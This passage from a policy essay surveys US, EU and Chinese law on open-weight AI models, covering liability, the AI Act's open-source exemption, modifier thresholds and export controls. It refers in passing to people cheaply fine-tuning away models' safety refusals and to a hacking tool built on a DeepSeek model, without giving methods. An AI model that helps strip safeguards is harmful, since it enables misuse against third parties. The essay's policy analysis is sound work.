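No U.S. federal law settles who is responsible when someone strips a model's safeguards and a third person uses the altered copy to cause harm. The victim could sue the person who caused the harm, but that person may be impossible to find. If the victim sued the original developer, the developer would argue that somebody else had altered its product. The victim could reply that the developer knew this would happen, because people routinely remove the refusals from popular open models.

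In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have extended a developer's duty of care to fine-tuned copies of its largest models unless the fine-tuning cost more than 10 million dollars. Critics feared that no company would publish a large model under this rule, and the governor vetoed the bill.

### Measures against Chinese models

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The United States had not banned these Chinese models as of October 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes the US approach as a mix of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according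 to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

In November the Trump administration considered requiring American companies that use Chinese models to disclose this on their websites. The requirement would cover Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the idea would become a formal rule.

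Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report comparing Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress funded a 5 billion dollar programme to replace. Models are harder to trace than that equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies the committees investigated used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

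Disclosure would help a business or its customers avoid a supplier they distrust. It would do very little about deliberate misuse, since criminals will not disclose which model they use. The Entity List has a similar gap. It restricts American exports to the companies on it but does not restrict what Americans get from them, so Americans can still download Z.ai's GLM-5.3 even though Z.ai is on the list.

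The Commerce Department can restrict business dealings in technology from foreign adversaries, a power that Cheung and Wang do not discuss. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software. Kaspersky had to bill its customers and send them updates, which a ban could stop, but a published model keeps working without any contact with its developer. A ban on downloading weights might also face a free-speech challenge, because American courts have treated computer source code as a form of speech.

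### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

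The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define such licences narrowly, excluding any that forbid commercial use or make large users negotiate separate terms. Moonshot AI and Z.ai both attach revenue conditions to their leading models, so these models' licences would probably not qualify.

The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The exemption exists because public weights let outsiders examine a model, which partly replaces the paperwork, but this transparency does not make a dangerous model less dangerous. The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

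A threshold based on computing power can miss capable models. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters a model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A hypothetical model that uses 50 billion parameters at each step and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. Models such as Kimi K3 use only a small part of their weights at each step, so a model can be very large and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users, but it has to investigate and decide each case itself.

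### What the Code of Practice asks

Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice, also from July 2025, to show how they will meet their duties under the Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to systemic-risk models, signatories have to consider cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Two of the Code's requirements matter particularly for open weights. Testers should try to draw as much capability from the model as a realistic attacker could, which for an open model amounts to worst-case testing. Safeguards should also withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning well enough for the way the developer plans to release the model.

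No known safeguard reliably withstands a determined team that has the model's weights. Read strictly, the Code would therefore rule out the open release of any model with a seriously dangerous ability. But each developer proposes its own limit for acceptable risk, so the effect depends largely on how firmly the Commission challenges those limits. Meta declined to sign the Code when it appeared. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

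Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model. A recall can't remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, so the Commission has the most leverage over an open-weight model before its release, although that may also be when it knows the least about the model.

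### When a modifier becomes responsible

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold exempts a small firm that adapts a model to Estonian legal documents from a provider's obligations, along with almost everyone who removes safeguards.

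The House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. If a model cost 300 million dollars to train, and cost is proportional to computing power, a modifier would have to spend more than 100 million dollars to count as a new provider. That is 20,000 times the cost of a 5,000 dollar alteration. The rule is based on how much work went into modifying the model, regardless of how much more dangerous the model became.

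Product liability law is stricter. Under EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer. If a company sold an altered medical model that injured a patient, the patient could claim compensation without proving negligence. The rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts an altered model for free would probably not be liable under them.

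The EU's ban on nudification apps, which has applied since 2 December 2026, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban depends on a system's purpose, regardless of how much computing power went into it. A business that offers a nudification app in the EU breaks the law whether the app uses an open or a closed model.

The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law has to cover cases such as a man making sexual deepfakes of a former partner at home. A separate EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to create and publicly share such images when this is likely to cause serious harm.

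### Chinese guidance and law

China's main official document on these risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published it on 14 September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework lists faults in both closed and open models. Outsiders struggle to audit a closed model's safeguards, while people can remove or weaken those of an open model, and nobody can repair every copy.

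Tse and colleagues report that TC260 recommends that open-model developers and open-source communities cooperate more closely to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the framework also prohibits certain conduct by people who download and use open models. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed there, explains that the framework is not mandatory but gives regulators a standard for judging companies. Chinese companies therefore have a reason to follow it even though it is voluntary.

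Binding Chinese law deals mostly with services. Rules from 2023 cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, many of which must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A developer that only published weights would largely fall outside these rules, but DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai also run public services. A company that offers an altered copy of a released model as a public chatbot takes on a provider's duties. China's legislature has put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that it has published no official draft.

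Chinese courts will look for fault when software causes harm. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, harm alone does not make the provider of a generative AI service liable. If an altered open model caused harm, a court would presumably ask whether the original developer and the person who altered it had each taken reasonable care.

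### Will Beijing restrict its best models?

Chinese scholars have proposed much tougher rules. At a round table held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of regulation. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would require a security assessment and be subject to export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed.

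Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing any model weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, this ban would have prohibited the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

These proposals are not law, but Cheung and Wang think they are gaining support. The Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. DeepSeek has set its own conditions for openly releasing its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

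The Chinese government also has strong reasons to keep models open. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run open models offline on secret data, and foreign countries that adopt them may also adopt Chinese technical standards. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have enough computing power to use them at a threatening scale. That argument is weaker for hacking, where one rented machine could be enough to do serious damage. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks China has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

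### One file, many countries

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea can prosecute the attacker if it finds them, but it had no say in whether developers in China released the tool or the model.

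A government can forbid its own developers to publish weights, but it can't easily stop its residents from downloading weights published abroad. If the United States had forbidden Meta and Amazon to publish models in 2026, criminals in Ohio could still have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable Chinese model. A Chinese rule on publication would therefore limit what those criminals can download more than an American rule would.

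National rules could still work if a few governments adopted similar ones, because very few companies can afford to train a leading model. The developers of all the prominent open-weight models of late 2026 are in the United States, China and France. Violations would be easy to notice, though only once the weights were public. But each government would have to give up some influence abroad, which is a large part of why they support open models.

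### The remaining points of control

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Governments can act at several points after the weights are published, some of them outside export law.

A government can order a hosting platform within its jurisdiction to remove a model, but somebody else can host the same file in another country. Removal therefore probably works best for a narrow class of altered copies that many countries are willing to outlaw, such as image models fine-tuned to produce child abuse material.

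Cloud companies that check their customers may catch people who rent processors to run the largest models, but not an operation like CopyCop, which used a small model.

Governments can also limit who trains the next model. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule may slow Chinese developers down, but it could also give them more reason to publish weights. Cheung and Wang argue that China supports open models partly because it is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Publishing a model lets developers elsewhere help to improve it.

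Criminal laws against fraud, hacking and sexual deepfakes apply whatever model the offender used and wherever its developer is based. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Such laws deter people who fear being caught, but they do much less against a propagandist whose own government protects him. In biology, screening DNA orders matters more, because a prosecution after an engineered epidemic would come far too late.
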